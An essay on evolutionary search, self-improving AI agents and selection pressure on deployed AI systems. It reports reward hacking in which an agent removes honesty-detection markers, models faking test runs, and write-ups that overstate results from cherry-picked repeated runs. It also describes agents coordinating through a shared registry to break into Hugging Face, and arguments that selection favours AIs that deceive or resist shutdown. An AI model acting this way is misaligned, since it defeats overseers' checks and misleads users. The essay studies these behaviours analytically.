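Google uses some of the evolved programs. One decides which machine should run each job in the company's data centres, and it recovers on average 0.7% of Google's computing capacity. Another splits up the matrix multiplications used in training Gemini, which made that step 23% faster and cut total training time by 1%. The engineers limited the damage a bad program could do. The first program only ranks machines that can already run the job, and the second changes how the work is divided but not the calculation. The engineers also tested both programs on data not used in the search.

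### Sixty-seven problems

In a larger study, *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, including the mathematician Terence Tao, ran AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. They found that it rediscovered the best known answer in most cases and improved on it in several, and they also reported its failures.

It can help to search among programs instead of among answers. Suppose the goal is a network of 50 points with as many links as possible but no loops of three or four links. A local rule that adds and removes single links tends to stop at one of many irregular local optima. The best network is highly regular, so a short program can generate it, while the irregular ones may have no short program. Searching among programs therefore favours regular answers.

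For most problems, the team went further and evolved programs that do the searching. Each program might get 100 seconds to improve the best object found so far. Programs that made large, rough improvements did well early in a run, and later programs specialised in fine adjustments. One suggestion from the language model could set off millions of trials that each took little compute, so there was far more searching than one would guess from the number of suggestions.

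The choice of score mattered as much as it did in the weasel program. In one problem, the goal was to arrange cylinders so that they all touch one another. A score based on the distances between the cylinders worked better and faster than the obvious score, the number of touching pairs. That number doesn't change as two cylinders move closer together until they touch.

Advice from people also made a large difference. One problem asks for the smallest set of points, in a finite grid of q² points, that has a certain property involving lines. Without hints, AlphaEvolve found sets that left out a number of points proportional to q log q. The researchers then told it that a set could leave out about q^(3/2) points, which is many more when q is large, but not how to find such a set. AlphaEvolve immediately found sets that left out on the order of q^(3/2) points, and it eventually matched the known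 result. Georgiev and colleagues report that experts in a problem always got much better results than other users.

They needed up to a few hours, on average, to set up a problem. By contrast, *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of mathematicians using AlphaEvolve, reports that experts spent many months discovering the constraints and scores that led to valid solutions. Both accounts can be true if people can make a first attempt in hours but need many revisions to get a score they can trust.

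### Fixing loose checkers

Many of those revisions are necessary because the search exploits mistakes in the test, as it did with Sims's falling creatures. Georgiev and colleagues call this a "cheating phenomenon". One source of trouble was a checker that tested a condition at a finite number of points when it had to hold at infinitely many. For example, if a function has to be positive everywhere but the checker tests only a thousand points, a function that dips below zero between two of them will pass.

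Tao described two cases in a blog post about the project. In one, the goal was a polygon in which every corner is equally far from four others. The checker accepted distances as equal if they agreed to many decimal places, and AlphaEvolve put many of the corners in almost the same spot, so that unequal distances passed the check. Exact arithmetic removes this loophole, as does interval arithmetic, which tracks the largest possible error in every number.

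The other case was the moving sofa problem, which asks for the largest flat shape that can get round a right-angled corner in a corridor. A checker that tests the sofa's position only at certain moments will miss a sofa that cuts through the wall between those moments. The team therefore scored each sofa only on the parts that provably stayed inside the corridor the whole time. With that score, AlphaEvolve rediscovered the best known sofa.

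A checker like this may reject some valid answers, but it never accepts an invalid one, so we can trust a high score. Mathematicians can build such checkers because they can define exactly what they want. The physicists who gave up on their search for carbon structures had only a model of the forces between atoms, and each time they fixed an error in the model, the search found others.

### An agent that edits itself

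AlphaEvolve improves whatever program it is given. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to the program that makes the edits. Its name comes from the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the rewrite will help. Such proofs are impossible to get in practice, so the newer system uses tests instead.

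One system evolves coding agents, each consisting of a language model and the code that gives it tools and organises its work. The model stays fixed, and only the code changes. In each round, an agent reads the records of its own attempts at programming tasks, proposes a new feature for itself and edits its own code to add it. The modified agent joins an archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent. High-scoring agents with few offspring are the most likely to become parents, but every agent in the archive has some chance.

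Over 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, rose from 20% to 50%. One useful change let the agent replace a specific piece of text instead of rewriting an entire file. Another made it attempt a task several times and pick the best attempt. The run took about two weeks.

The archive was important. The line of descent that led to the best agent included two drops in score, and the lineage that reached EQU in Avida had also included drops. When Zhang and colleagues always built on the latest working agent, one bad edit made later improvements harder, and the final result was worse. Progress also levelled off early when the original agent made all the edits, which suggests that the improved agents were better at improving themselves.

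The gains carried over to models that had played no part in the search:

| Language model | Original agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (used in the search) | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |

These are old models, and Zhang and colleagues note that newer ones need less help from the surrounding code on such tasks.

### Gaming a test of honesty

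Zhang and colleagues then used the system to correct a form of dishonesty. When its input was very long, the model sometimes wrote out a test run that had never happened and reported that every test had passed. To detect this, the researchers had the agent's code add special markers to the record whenever the agent actually used a tool. If the model wrote those markers itself, it was faking tool use. An agent could score up to 2.0, with one point for avoiding such fakes and one for using tools consistently.

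In a run of 150 rounds, agent 96 scored 1.67 by making real progress on the problem. Agent 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications in its lineage. It got this score by removing the code that added the markers the checker looked for, although its instructions said not to change them, and the model could still invent test results.

The agents couldn't see the checking code, and a comment in agent 114's edit describes it as a switch to a more structured format, so the edit may not have been an attempt to cheat. Whether or not it was, selection by score would have favoured agent 114 over the more honest agent 96. The researchers found the problem because they could read what had changed. They also report that this kind of gaming was more frequent when agents could see the checking code.

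### Simpler loops and newer systems

Later systems have changed how agents are selected and modified. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which decides whether to build on an agent by how well all its descendants perform. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes Hyperagents, which can also modify the procedure for making modifications. The method has also spread beyond the large companies. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open system, matches or beats AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks.

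The most popular loop of 2026 is much simpler. In Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch, an agent edits the script that trains a small language model, runs it, and keeps the edit if the model comes out better. *Autoresearch* (swyx, 2026) reports that only about 20 of about 700 changes helped, but together they cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

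Other tasks of this kind show both real gains and familiar problems. Import AI (2026) reports that Locus, a system from the startup Intology, scored 44.7% on PostTrainBench, which measures how much an AI system can improve an existing model by further training. This beat the other AI agents, and with a huge amount of computing power Locus also beat the human baseline. The title of *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes both a record and a case of reward hacking, on a task where the goal was to train an image recogniser to 94% accuracy in less time.

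Some improvements are harder to reach by small edits. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes how a human-invented update rule called Muon cut the time by 21% in one step in a public contest to train a small language model quickly. The same essay describes an AI system that beat the best human-written versions of a program for graphics chips by more than 15%. The experts who set the task called the system's strategy "similar to the current best humans, but executed better".

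### Epoch AI's test of invention

In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI reported a test of whether AI agents could come up with something like Muon (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had to invent a training method that beat a strong existing one. The target was the gain from SDPO, a recent method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither agent had seen the SDPO paper, and each got 3,000 hours of graphics-chip time and no internet access.

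By a generous measure, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. At similar training times, and excluding the part of its score that came from breaking the task's rules, it achieved 15%, apparently by copying earlier methods. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both models' write-ups overstated the results. When progress stalled, the models repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores. This can make a useless method look good, because scores vary by chance. If they typically vary by one point, the best of 20 identical runs will be about 1.9 points above average. The transcripts show that both models recognised the problem. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Keeping the highest of many noisy scores can overstate the result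 even when the write-up is honest, so the winner needs to be tested again.

Newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, but they still didn't match the method. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score with a partial reimplementation of SDPO, which it didn't credit. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several poor results. The original Fable 5 also fell short when the researchers gave it the paper. So part of the difficulty was implementing the method.

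AI may still contribute substantially to AI research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises an investigation of Anthropic by the evaluation group METR, which estimates that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as before (range roughly 1.3 to 3 times) and that AI's own work probably accounts for most of the acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes from the same report that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. Epoch AI tested for one substantial invention, but a company can also speed up considerably through many smaller improvements. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, Anthropic makes a similar distinction and says that Claude can handle the incremental work between major shifts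 in approach.

### Where the improvements come from

Selection does contribute to these results. Novikov and colleagues tried giving the language model the same starting program every time, instead of programs from earlier rounds. With the same computing budget, the results were clearly worse on both problems they tested.

Researchers had applied similar selection rules to programs for decades, but language models proposed better changes. In the matrix run, one edit replaced a standard update rule with an improved version from the research literature, and others added random noise to help the search explore. Random changes to a program's text would almost never produce either kind of edit. Results also got worse when Novikov and colleagues used only a small model or left background information out of the prompt.

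Feldman's theorem had already shown that well-chosen mutations let selection carry out sophisticated procedures. Nobody has to design the mutations any more, but much of the knowledge in them comes from people who wrote about mathematics and programming. A count of AlphaEvolve's trials also leaves out the training that produced Gemini. These systems are therefore good evidence that a simple selection rule can reach chosen goals when the mutations draw on a great deal of knowledge, but weak evidence that it could do so without that knowledge.

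These systems also depend on the test used to score programs. Novikov and colleagues limit AlphaEvolve to problems that a computer can grade, and Georgiev and colleagues found that it did best where the score rises smoothly towards the goal. A method for multiplying matrices is either correct or not, and can be checked quickly. A method for training a model takes far longer to test and its score is noisy, so the same computing time allows fewer trials and each one gives less reliable information.

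Some goals have no automatic test. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents worked on the questions behind two unpublished studies. The agents managed the engineering but ignored explicit instructions about exploration time and paper length, and the researchers behind the original studies rejected both results. Experts can make a few such judgments, but a search like AlphaEvolve's needs thousands of them.

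## How slow evolution was, and what that says about AI

A search that needs thousands of expert judgments is too slow for people to run, but natural selection had more than 500 million years to get from the first nervous systems to the human brain. If repeated selection always needs that long, designers can't use it to build anything comparable. How long a designer would need depends on how much each generation contributed and how much of the evolutionary process the designer would have to repeat.

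### One bit per generation

Suppose every pair of parents has four children, and two of the four go on to have children of their own, so the population stays the same size. Selection can then eliminate half of each generation. One bit of information is the answer to one yes-or-no question, which also eliminates half of the possibilities.

If half of the children carry version A of a gene and half carry version B, and only the A children survive, the whole population now carries A. To do the same for two independent genes at once, selection would have to keep only the quarter of the children with the better version of both. If each pair had four children, only one would survive, so the population would halve every generation and soon die out.

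Selection can work faster in species with larger families. *Natural Selection’s Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* considers a species whose parents have 16 children, of whom two survive, and calculates that selection can supply at most three bits of information per generation, because halving 16 three times leaves two. Many genes can spread at the same time, but they share this limit because they all depend on the same deaths. Some of those deaths are accidents and others only remove new harmful mutations, so less than the full three bits is available for spreading improvements.

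The human and chimpanzee lines split about 250,000 generations ago. At one bit per generation, selection could have added at most 250,000 bits to the human line since then, or about 31 kilobytes, the size of a plain text file of 5,000 words. Roughly 20 million mutations have spread through the whole human line in that time, but the limit applies only to changes that selection controlled, and most of these mutations spread by chance and have no effect.

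In *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, Worden (2022) defends a limit of this kind and expects real rates to be well below it. His example is a trait, such as a new sense organ, that takes 40 bits to specify and raises fitness by 20%. No individual would get all 40 bits by luck, so the trait has to evolve in stages, say ten stages of four bits, each raising fitness by 2%. Each stage starts in about one individual in 16 and needs about 130 generations to reach half the population. The whole trait therefore takes about 1,300 generations, or about 0.03 bits per generation.

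Worden also applies the limit to the human brain, which grew rapidly for only about 2 million years, less than 1% of the time that animals have had brains. He therefore estimates that at most a few per cent of its design is new. On this view, human brains mostly have more of the same circuits found in other primates. If he is right, a large gain in ability may need little new design once a good learning system exists.

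### How sex speeds up selection

The physicist David MacKay argued in 1999 that sexual reproduction lets a species far exceed the one-bit limit. In his model, a genome is a list of G positions, each good or bad, and fitness is the number of good ones. The population doubles in each generation, and the fitter half survives.

If a genome has 10,000 positions set at random, the average individual has 5,000 good ones, and individuals typically differ from this average by about 50. Keeping the better half of the population raises the average by about 40. If each child were a copy of one parent, the survivors' descendants would soon be nearly alike, and further improvement would depend on new mutations. Sex mixes the survivors' genomes, so some children inherit good positions from both parents, and selection can raise the average by nearly as much in the next round.

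By MacKay's formula, all 10,000 positions are good after about 250 generations, an average of 40 bits per generation. The rate grows with the square root of the number of positions, G, so for a genome of 100 million positions it would be on the order of 10,000 bits per generation.

Worden objects that fitness is rarely a simple sum. A cell that breaks down food in a chain of reactions needs a working enzyme for each one, and if one enzyme fails, improving the others doesn't help. MacKay's model also starts with half of the positions already good, whereas a real population has to discover most improvements first.

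MacKay's fitness landscape is essentially the same as the weasel program's. The success of animal breeders suggests that adding up the separate effects of genes is a fair approximation for traits such as growth and egg number, but it is a poor one for the citrate transporter in Lenski's bacteria, whose value depended on other mutations. MacKay's point about sex has lasted, and *On Non-Random Mating, Adaptive Evolution, and Information Theory* credits him with showing that sex, by mixing genes, lets selection gather information faster.

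Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, prove a more general limit. They measure information by how far selection moves a population from where chance alone would have taken it. In one generation, this can grow by at most

k × N × C bits,

where N is the size of the population and C measures how much individuals differ in their chances of reproducing. The factor k is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 for sexual reproduction in which selection acts on both parents.

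This limit is about N times as high as the early ones, which assumed strong selection. If only the carriers of a new gene may breed, the gene takes over in a single generation, but all of that generation's selection has gone into one gene. Weak selection on many genes is far more efficient. Hledík and colleagues simulated 40 individuals with 1,000 genes, each of which changed fitness by 1%. Selection shifted each gene by less than a tenth of a bit, which added up to 88 bits across all the genes, and the individuals differed very little in fitness.

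The limit is 600 bits per generation with 10,000 breeding individuals and a C of only 0.03. Hledík and colleagues calculate that this rate would be enough to specify a tenth of the human genome in a million generations. They think this is unlikely to have happened, because some of the selection was probably strong and changing conditions could have reversed earlier gains. The table applies each rate to the time since the human and chimpanzee lines split.

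| Assumption | Bits per generation | Total over 250,000 generations |
|---|---|---|
| Worden's example of a 40-bit trait | 0.03 | about 1 kilobyte |
| Keeping the better half | 1 | about 31 kilobytes |
| Hledík and colleagues' limit, with weak selection on many genes | 600 | about 19 megabytes |

Nobody knows where in this range human evolution fell. Even 19 megabytes is tiny next to the hundreds of gigabytes that a large language model's parameters can fill. But a genome only has to specify a brain that can learn, while a model's parameters also hold what it has learned.

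### How much computation would it take to repeat evolution?

A designer could try to copy evolution literally, by simulating it. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence*, estimate the computing power needed to rerun a billion years of evolving nervous systems in one year:

1. About 10^19 insects are alive at any time. If each has as many neurons as a fruit fly, 10^5, that makes 10^24 neurons.
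2. Allowing for all other animals raises the total to about 10^25.
3. Simulating one neuron takes about one operation per second in a very abstract model and about 10^10 in a very detailed one.
4. The simulation has to run a billion times faster than life.

Multiplying these figures gives 10^34 to 10^44 operations per second. Shulman and Bostrom put the lower end at 10^31, which is less than their own figures imply. The fastest supercomputer at the time performed 10^16, and they concluded that even another century of growth at the usual pace would not close the gap.

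Ajeya Cotra made a similar estimate in a 2020 draft report on when AI might transform the world. One of its benchmarks, the "evolution anchor", is the total computation that nervous systems have performed since they first appeared. The estimate assumes about 10^21 animals alive at a time, most of them with nervous systems like a tiny worm's, which perform about 10^4 operations per second. Nervous systems have existed for roughly 10^16 seconds, so the total is

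10^21 × 10^4 × 10^16 = 10^41 operations.

Cotra gave this benchmark a weight of 10% in the forecast. Another benchmark in the report counts the operations one human brain performs while growing up, about 10^24. The two differ by a factor of 10^17, so the computation needed depends heavily on whether developers have to repeat the search for a good brain or only the learning that one brain does.

Even a designer who repeated evolution's search could skip much of it. Shulman and Bostrom point out that much of the selection in evolution acted on things unrelated to intelligence, such as the contest between immune systems and parasites. Intelligence also uses energy and delays maturity, so selection often worked against it. Evolution keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal, and it can't use the results of one mutation to predict the effects of similar ones. A designer could avoid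 all this and test for intelligence directly. Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether this would shrink the search by a factor of 10^5 or 10^25.

Shulman and Bostrom's estimate could be too low, because it covers simulating brains but not the environment around them. Evolution took place in a real environment, which a computer would have to simulate. If intelligence evolves only in surroundings as rich as nature, simulating those surroundings could take more computation than simulating the animals. Shulman and Bostrom doubt this, and expect an artificial environment designed to reward reasoning to work better than a copy of nature.

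Training runs use far less computation than the evolution anchor. Epoch AI estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 operations to train Grok 4, one of the largest runs of 2025. Developers publish little about their 2026 runs, but the anchor would be two trillion times larger than even a run a hundred times the size of Grok 4's. Yet the leading models of 2026 often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved famous open problems in mathematics.

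So developers got these abilities without repeating evolution, but they did build on its results. Language models learn from text that people wrote, through training methods that people designed, and evolution had already produced those people's brains. The comparison shows how much work a designer can skip by building on evolution's results, but not how much work selection would need to produce intelligence in a world that had none.

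### Evolution may have been lucky

All these estimates assume that one run of evolution is enough to produce intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom warn that we can't take this for granted. Whether intelligent beings eventually evolve on most planets with life or on only one in 10^1000, all those who look into their origins will find that evolution produced intelligence on their planet. This is an observation selection effect, because nobody is around to observe the failures. Our existence is therefore poor evidence that intelligence evolves easily.

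The effect could make the evolution anchor far too low. If one planet in a billion succeeds, someone simulating evolution should expect to simulate about a billion planets, which would take 10^50 operations instead of 10^41.

Octopuses, crows and elephants provide evidence that avoids the problem, because they evolved impressive learning abilities separately from us and we could have existed without them. This suggests that evolution can get from a simple nervous system to a clever animal without extraordinary luck. But these animals aren't evidence about the earlier steps, which they share with us, or about the step to complex technology, which only our lineage took.

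If an evolutionary step is so unlikely that it never happens on most planets, then on the planets where it does happen, it will usually have taken a large part of the time available. The step from our common ancestor with chimpanzees to modern humans took only about 6 million years, so it probably wasn't that unlikely.

How much such evidence shows about how easily intelligence evolves depends on an open philosophical question about what we should infer from our own existence. Under the self-indication assumption, your existence favours theories on which there are many observers. This supports the view that intelligence evolves easily, even without any fossil evidence, which some philosophers find suspicious. The main alternative, the self-sampling assumption, treats you as a random draw from the observers who actually exist, so the evidence has to come from the evolutionary record.

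Shulman and Bostrom find that, without the self-indication assumption, the record is still compatible with intelligence being extremely hard to evolve, although it rules out many specific reasons it might be. The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) quotes their conclusion that selection effects "do not cripple the evolutionary argument".

The warning mattered more in 2012, when evolution was the best evidence that anything could produce general intelligence. AI developers' success is better evidence about whether engineers can build capable systems, because it does not have the same bias. People would still have been here to notice if every attempt at AI had failed.

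### Why did human abilities grow so quickly?

Evolution was gradual for hundreds of millions of years, yet humans went from stone tools to spacecraft in a tiny fraction of that time. Soares predicts that AI abilities will also jump suddenly, which he calls the "sharp left turn". Pope argues that the human jump had a specific cause that AI training lacks.

Pope assumes that a brain makes at least two small adjustments per second as it learns. That comes to about 1.2 billion over a 20-year generation, while selection changes the genes only once. Before culture, nearly everything an animal had learned disappeared when it died. If culture preserves even one ten-thousandth of what people learn, each generation adds the equivalent of about 100,000 adjustments to shared knowledge, so Pope concludes that culture advances about 100,000 times faster than genetic evolution. The figure is very rough,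 since nobody knows how many adjustments in a brain equal one round of selection. But even if it is a hundred times too high, culture would still advance about 1,000 times faster.

AI developers put most of their computing power into one large training run and keep what the model learns. Evolution before culture was more like training millions of models, deleting them all and then slightly changing the design. Developers do start each new model from scratch, but it uses so much more computation than the last one that reusing the earlier work would add little. Pope concludes that AI training doesn't waste a huge amount of learning that a single change could suddenly recover.

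He still thinks AI progress could speed up sharply if AI systems contribute to AI research or collect their own training data. He expects either change to produce a smaller jump than culture did for humans, and he thinks researchers can study both in advance with existing systems.

In *We don’t understand what happened with culture enough*, Jan Kulveit calls Pope's history something between speculative and wrong. Animals have many ways to pass on what they acquire during their lives without changing their genes. Young animals imitate their parents, and beavers leave dams to the next generation. Monkeys have "mirror" neurons, which fire both when the monkey acts and when it sees another do the same thing. These are about 10% of neurons in some parts of the cortex, which suggests a large capacity for learning by imitation. Kulveit asks why animals did not evolve to pass on more learning long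 before humans, if doing so was so valuable.

He suggests that culture was a second evolutionary process, in which ideas and practices spread from brain to brain and the useful ones survived. It ran much faster than genetic evolution and led to things such as the use of fire, language and trade. He imagines a spell of exactly 128 bits that gives anyone who can repeat it a 50% advantage. Even animals well able to pass the spell on would gain nothing until one of them discovered it. Progress would then be sudden, but not because of how much learning is lost when animals die.

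One commenter answered that animals without language can't pass on general knowledge about the world. Kulveit replied that language is the sort of invention that could arrive suddenly. Another commenter doubted that the human jump was sudden. *Homo sapiens* appeared about 300,000 years ago but took up farming only about 12,000 years ago, independently in several places. These dates fit a slow build-up of culture better than a single genetic change, though a warmer climate may also have mattered.

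Kulveit also disputes the claim about AI. He suggests explaining something new to GPT-4, opening a fresh chat to see whether the model retains it, and then trying the same with a human. A chat doesn't change a model's parameters, so much of what the model works out there is lost unless someone saves it or trains a later model on it. This resembles the loss at death in Pope's account, though a saved transcript is much easier to pass on than an animal's experience.

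Zvi Mowshowitz disagrees with Pope's conclusion that evolution provides no evidence. He argues that if human abilities had risen gradually over millions of years, people would have taken that as a reason to expect gradual progress in AI, so the jump that did happen must be some evidence against it. He also thinks that Pope's two exceptions closely resemble culture. When AI systems do AI research, earlier systems help to produce better later ones, much as people teach their children. If such systems match human researchers, work faster and can run as many copies at once, Mowshowitz sees no reason for the speed-up to be small.

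Kulveit makes a good case that nobody understands the human jump well enough to rule out a similar one. But this ignorance also weakens any forecast that AI will repeat it. Pope's description of training is stronger than his history, because it rests on how developers spend their computing power. There is now direct evidence about AI research done by AI. METR estimates that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as before, which is a substantial acceleration but far from a factor of 100,000. The estimate covers only an early stage, so it can't show how large the effect will become.

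### Which searches will be slow?

Most causes of evolution's slowness don't apply to a designed search. Human generations last about 25 years, but a computer that tests one variant per second can complete 250,000 rounds in less than three days. The designer can also reward the desired ability directly and keep a good variant that an accident would have killed in nature.

Designers can get more information from each trial, too. Suppose that a language model has no idea which of 100,000 possible words or parts of words comes next in a text. Finding out supplies about 17 bits. At that rate, 15,000 of them supply as much information as the one-bit limit allows for all of human evolution since the split from chimpanzees. (The amount per word falls as the model's predictions improve.)

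A faster search still fails if it needs exponentially many trials, as the proofs about parity show. It can also be slow when each trial takes a long time and returns only a pass or a fail. Each result carries at most one bit, however good the method that proposed the variant, so a thousand trials supply at most 125 bytes. This hardly matters for a program that runs in a second, but when a drug takes years to test, researchers can run only a few trials and have to rely on theory, earlier data and detailed measurements of each patient.

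AI training comes closer to this situation as tasks get longer. If an agent works for a whole day and receives only a pass or a fail, the score provides at most one bit of information about the day's work. Developers can run many agents at once, or score the steps along the way if someone knows which steps are good.

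## AI systems that are copied and selected in use

A developer decides what to score when training an AI system, but after release many other people affect which systems spread. Customers choose between them, companies retire the ones that lose money, and engineers base new versions on the ones that did well, so no single designer sets the selection rule. Evolution is more than an analogy here because Lewontin's three principles apply directly: AI systems differ, some spread more than others, and new ones resemble the ones they came from.

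### Does competition favour selfish systems?

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues from these principles that the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish, meaning that they will behave in ways that help them spread at the expense of others, whether or not they have intentions. Suppose a company uses two equally good AI systems, one easy to switch off and the other built into everything the company does. If it has to drop one, it will drop the first. After many such decisions, most of the systems still running will be hard to switch off, although nobody wanted that.

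Hendrycks also imagines some companies telling their AI agents never to break the law, while others tell theirs not to get caught. The second kind of agent has all the first kind's options and a few others, so it will tend to earn more, and rivals will copy it. On this argument, a few careful developers can't solve the problem, because less careful ones will outcompete them.

Evolution has also produced altruism, but Hendrycks doubts that the usual causes of altruism would protect people from AI systems. Animals help those who can return the favour, but people would have little to offer far more capable AI systems. Animals help their relatives, but AI systems would be much more closely related to one another than to us. Cooperative groups sometimes beat selfish ones, but a group of AI systems would gain nothing by including people who slowed it down. He recommends combining several safeguards,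 such as better training objectives, internal constraints and regulation, and accepts that each has flaws.

His example of the law-breaking agent assumes that breaking the law pays. Where fines and lost customers cost more than the agent gains, companies that use it will do worse, so the argument depends on which violations people notice and punish.

### The comparison with domestic animals

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dog breeding meets them too. Breeders have often selected for obedience, and people tend to kill aggressive dogs or stop them from breeding. Selfishness is common in nature because it helps animals survive when nobody chooses which ones breed, but under domestication the breeders' wishes matter more.

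Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction, and by this standard AI systems are domesticated. AI now does much of the work of building new AI, but people still decide which systems to run and release. A domesticated system can still be dangerous, since an army could select AI weapons for killing. People who control reproduction can also get results they didn't intend, as the hen breeders did when they chose every parent and still got more violent hens.

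Boudry and Friederich also deny that market competition must make a technology more dangerous. Flying became safer while airlines competed, because passengers, regulators and courts punished airlines for accidents. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI is harder to regulate, because it has far more uses and its developers understand it less well. AI failures can also be harder to notice than plane crashes, since a customer may never find out that an AI agent misreported its work.

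A system that understood what people were selecting for could pretend to be docile. Boudry and Friederich reply that it would do so only if it were already selfish, so the argument comes close to assuming its conclusion. They add that natural selection could build up selfishness only if designers failed to correct it over many generations. The first reply works for systems that hide their aims, but a system that overstates its results can spread without hidden aims, as long as customers can't detect the overstatement.

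Both sides, including Boudry and Friederich, would expect selection to favour dangerous traits if AI systems escaped human control and copied themselves, like domestic animals that go feral.

Part of the dispute concerns something researchers could measure. The Price equation, which Hendrycks cites, divides the change in a population's average trait into two parts:

change in average = effect of selection + change from parents to successors.

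Suppose two equally popular AI systems cheat in 4% and 20% of their runs, for an average of 12%. If customers start using the more honest system three times as much as the other, the average falls to 8%. But if each system's successor cheats 5 percentage points more often, the average rises to 13%, even though customers favored the more honest system. To measure these effects in real systems, researchers could use the cheating rates for released models in Gray Swan's tracker, but they would also need to know how much people use each model and whether they chose it for its honesty or for something else.

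### AI systems that design their successors

*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models programs that design their own successors. People can't choose the designs and only decide how much computing power each program's successors get. This amount is the program's fitness. A successor may have little in common with its parent, and the process never returns to an earlier program.

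Fitness does not always rise under these rules. If every program designs a single successor slightly worse than itself, people have nothing better to fund, and fitness can fall towards zero.

A program's long-run success depends on its descendants' fitness as well as its own. Suppose program A has a fitness of 3 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while program B and all its descendants have a fitness of 2. After ten rounds, A's line has grown threefold and B's has grown 1,024-fold.

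Harris proves that average fitness approaches the highest level the programs can reach if two conditions hold:

- Fitness has an upper limit.
- Every program has at least some fixed chance, η, of producing a "locked" copy, which has the same fitness and only ever makes more copies of itself.

Locked copies preserve a good design even if its other successors are bad, like the archive that helped the self-editing coding agents. They also spread quickly. If a locked line doubles every round while everything else grows by half, it goes from 1% to about 76% of the population in 20 rounds. If fitness has no upper limit, new designs can keep overtaking the locked ones, and many of the new designs' successors may be useless. The theorem gives no number of rounds, so it doesn't show that the process is practical.

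Harris then supposes that evaluators can be fooled, and divides fitness into two parts:

fitness = gain from capability + gain from deceiving evaluators.

If programs inherit the two parts independently and the earlier conditions hold, both parts approach their maximum. A capable, honest program loses to an equally capable one that deceives.

This conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption that deception increases a program's fitness. If evaluators caught and punished it often enough, the second part would be negative and selection would remove deception. Harris's theorem shows that deception can spread even if the first program has no selfish aims, but it doesn't refute Boudry and Friederich, who expect people to select against deception.

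Harris suggests allocating computing power by objective tests instead of human judgment, which would remove the reward for fooling people. He acknowledges that programs could still exploit flaws in the tests. A high average also gives little assurance of safety if one bad program can cause a catastrophe.

His model doesn't include programs communicating, merging their code, or reacting to one another or to people. Leaving out communication already looks like a serious omission. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes an OpenAI test in summer 2026 in which roughly 1,200 agents, each in its own isolated environment, found a shared software registry and used it as a message board. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents helped break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

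### Why the safest-looking choice can end a lineage

Brennan and colleagues study agents that sometimes must choose between finishing a task and following a rule, for instance when someone asks for a confidential document. In each round of their model, all copies of an agent face the same choice, and the environment rewards the same action for every copy. Copies that take this action each make a fixed number of new copies, and the others make none.

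Suppose the environment rewards finishing the task in 80% of rounds and following the rule in the other 20%. A copy that always finishes the task has the best chance of success, 80%. But if every copy does this, the lineage disappears the first time the environment rewards the rule, which happens after five rounds on average.

A lineage can avoid this by dividing its copies. If 80% finish the task and 20% follow the rule, an individual copy succeeds with probability

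0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%,

but some copies survive every round. If each successful copy makes two new ones and a share f of the copies finish the task, the lineage's long-run growth per round is

2 × f^0.8 × (1 − f)^0.2.

| Copies that finish the task | Success rate of one copy | Growth of the lineage per round |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | × 1.00 |
| 80% | 68% | × 1.21 |
| 90% | 74% | × 1.16 |
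| 99% | 79.4% | × 0.79 |
| 100% | 80% | dies out |

The 80/20 mix grows fastest. Investors spread their money for a similar reason, since one total loss would cancel all their earlier gains.

This result depends on all the copies sharing their luck. If each customer judged one copy independently, always finishing the task would be best. If the copies share their luck in only half of the rounds, finishing it 88% of the time is best. The model also assumes that a copy that makes the wrong choice leaves no further copies. Companies can usually restore a model from storage, so real lineages are harder to wipe out, although a regulator could ban one after a serious violation.

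The 80/20 mix is best for the lineage because it matches what the environment rewards. A badly designed environment rewards bad conduct, so the mix may not be what people want.

Ordinary training may not produce the mix anyway. Brennan and colleagues trained small neural networks on a range of such choices. Networks that learned to predict which action the environment would reward came close to the right mixes if they kept training on all their past examples. Networks trained to repeat their own rewarded actions moved towards always choosing the action that was rewarded more often.

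### How later training undoes good conduct

An agent could learn the right mix from experience. Brennan and colleagues model this with a learner that keeps separate counts for each kind of situation. It starts out undecided, and the share of its copies that finish the task is

(1 + times the task was rewarded) / (2 + times the situation arose).

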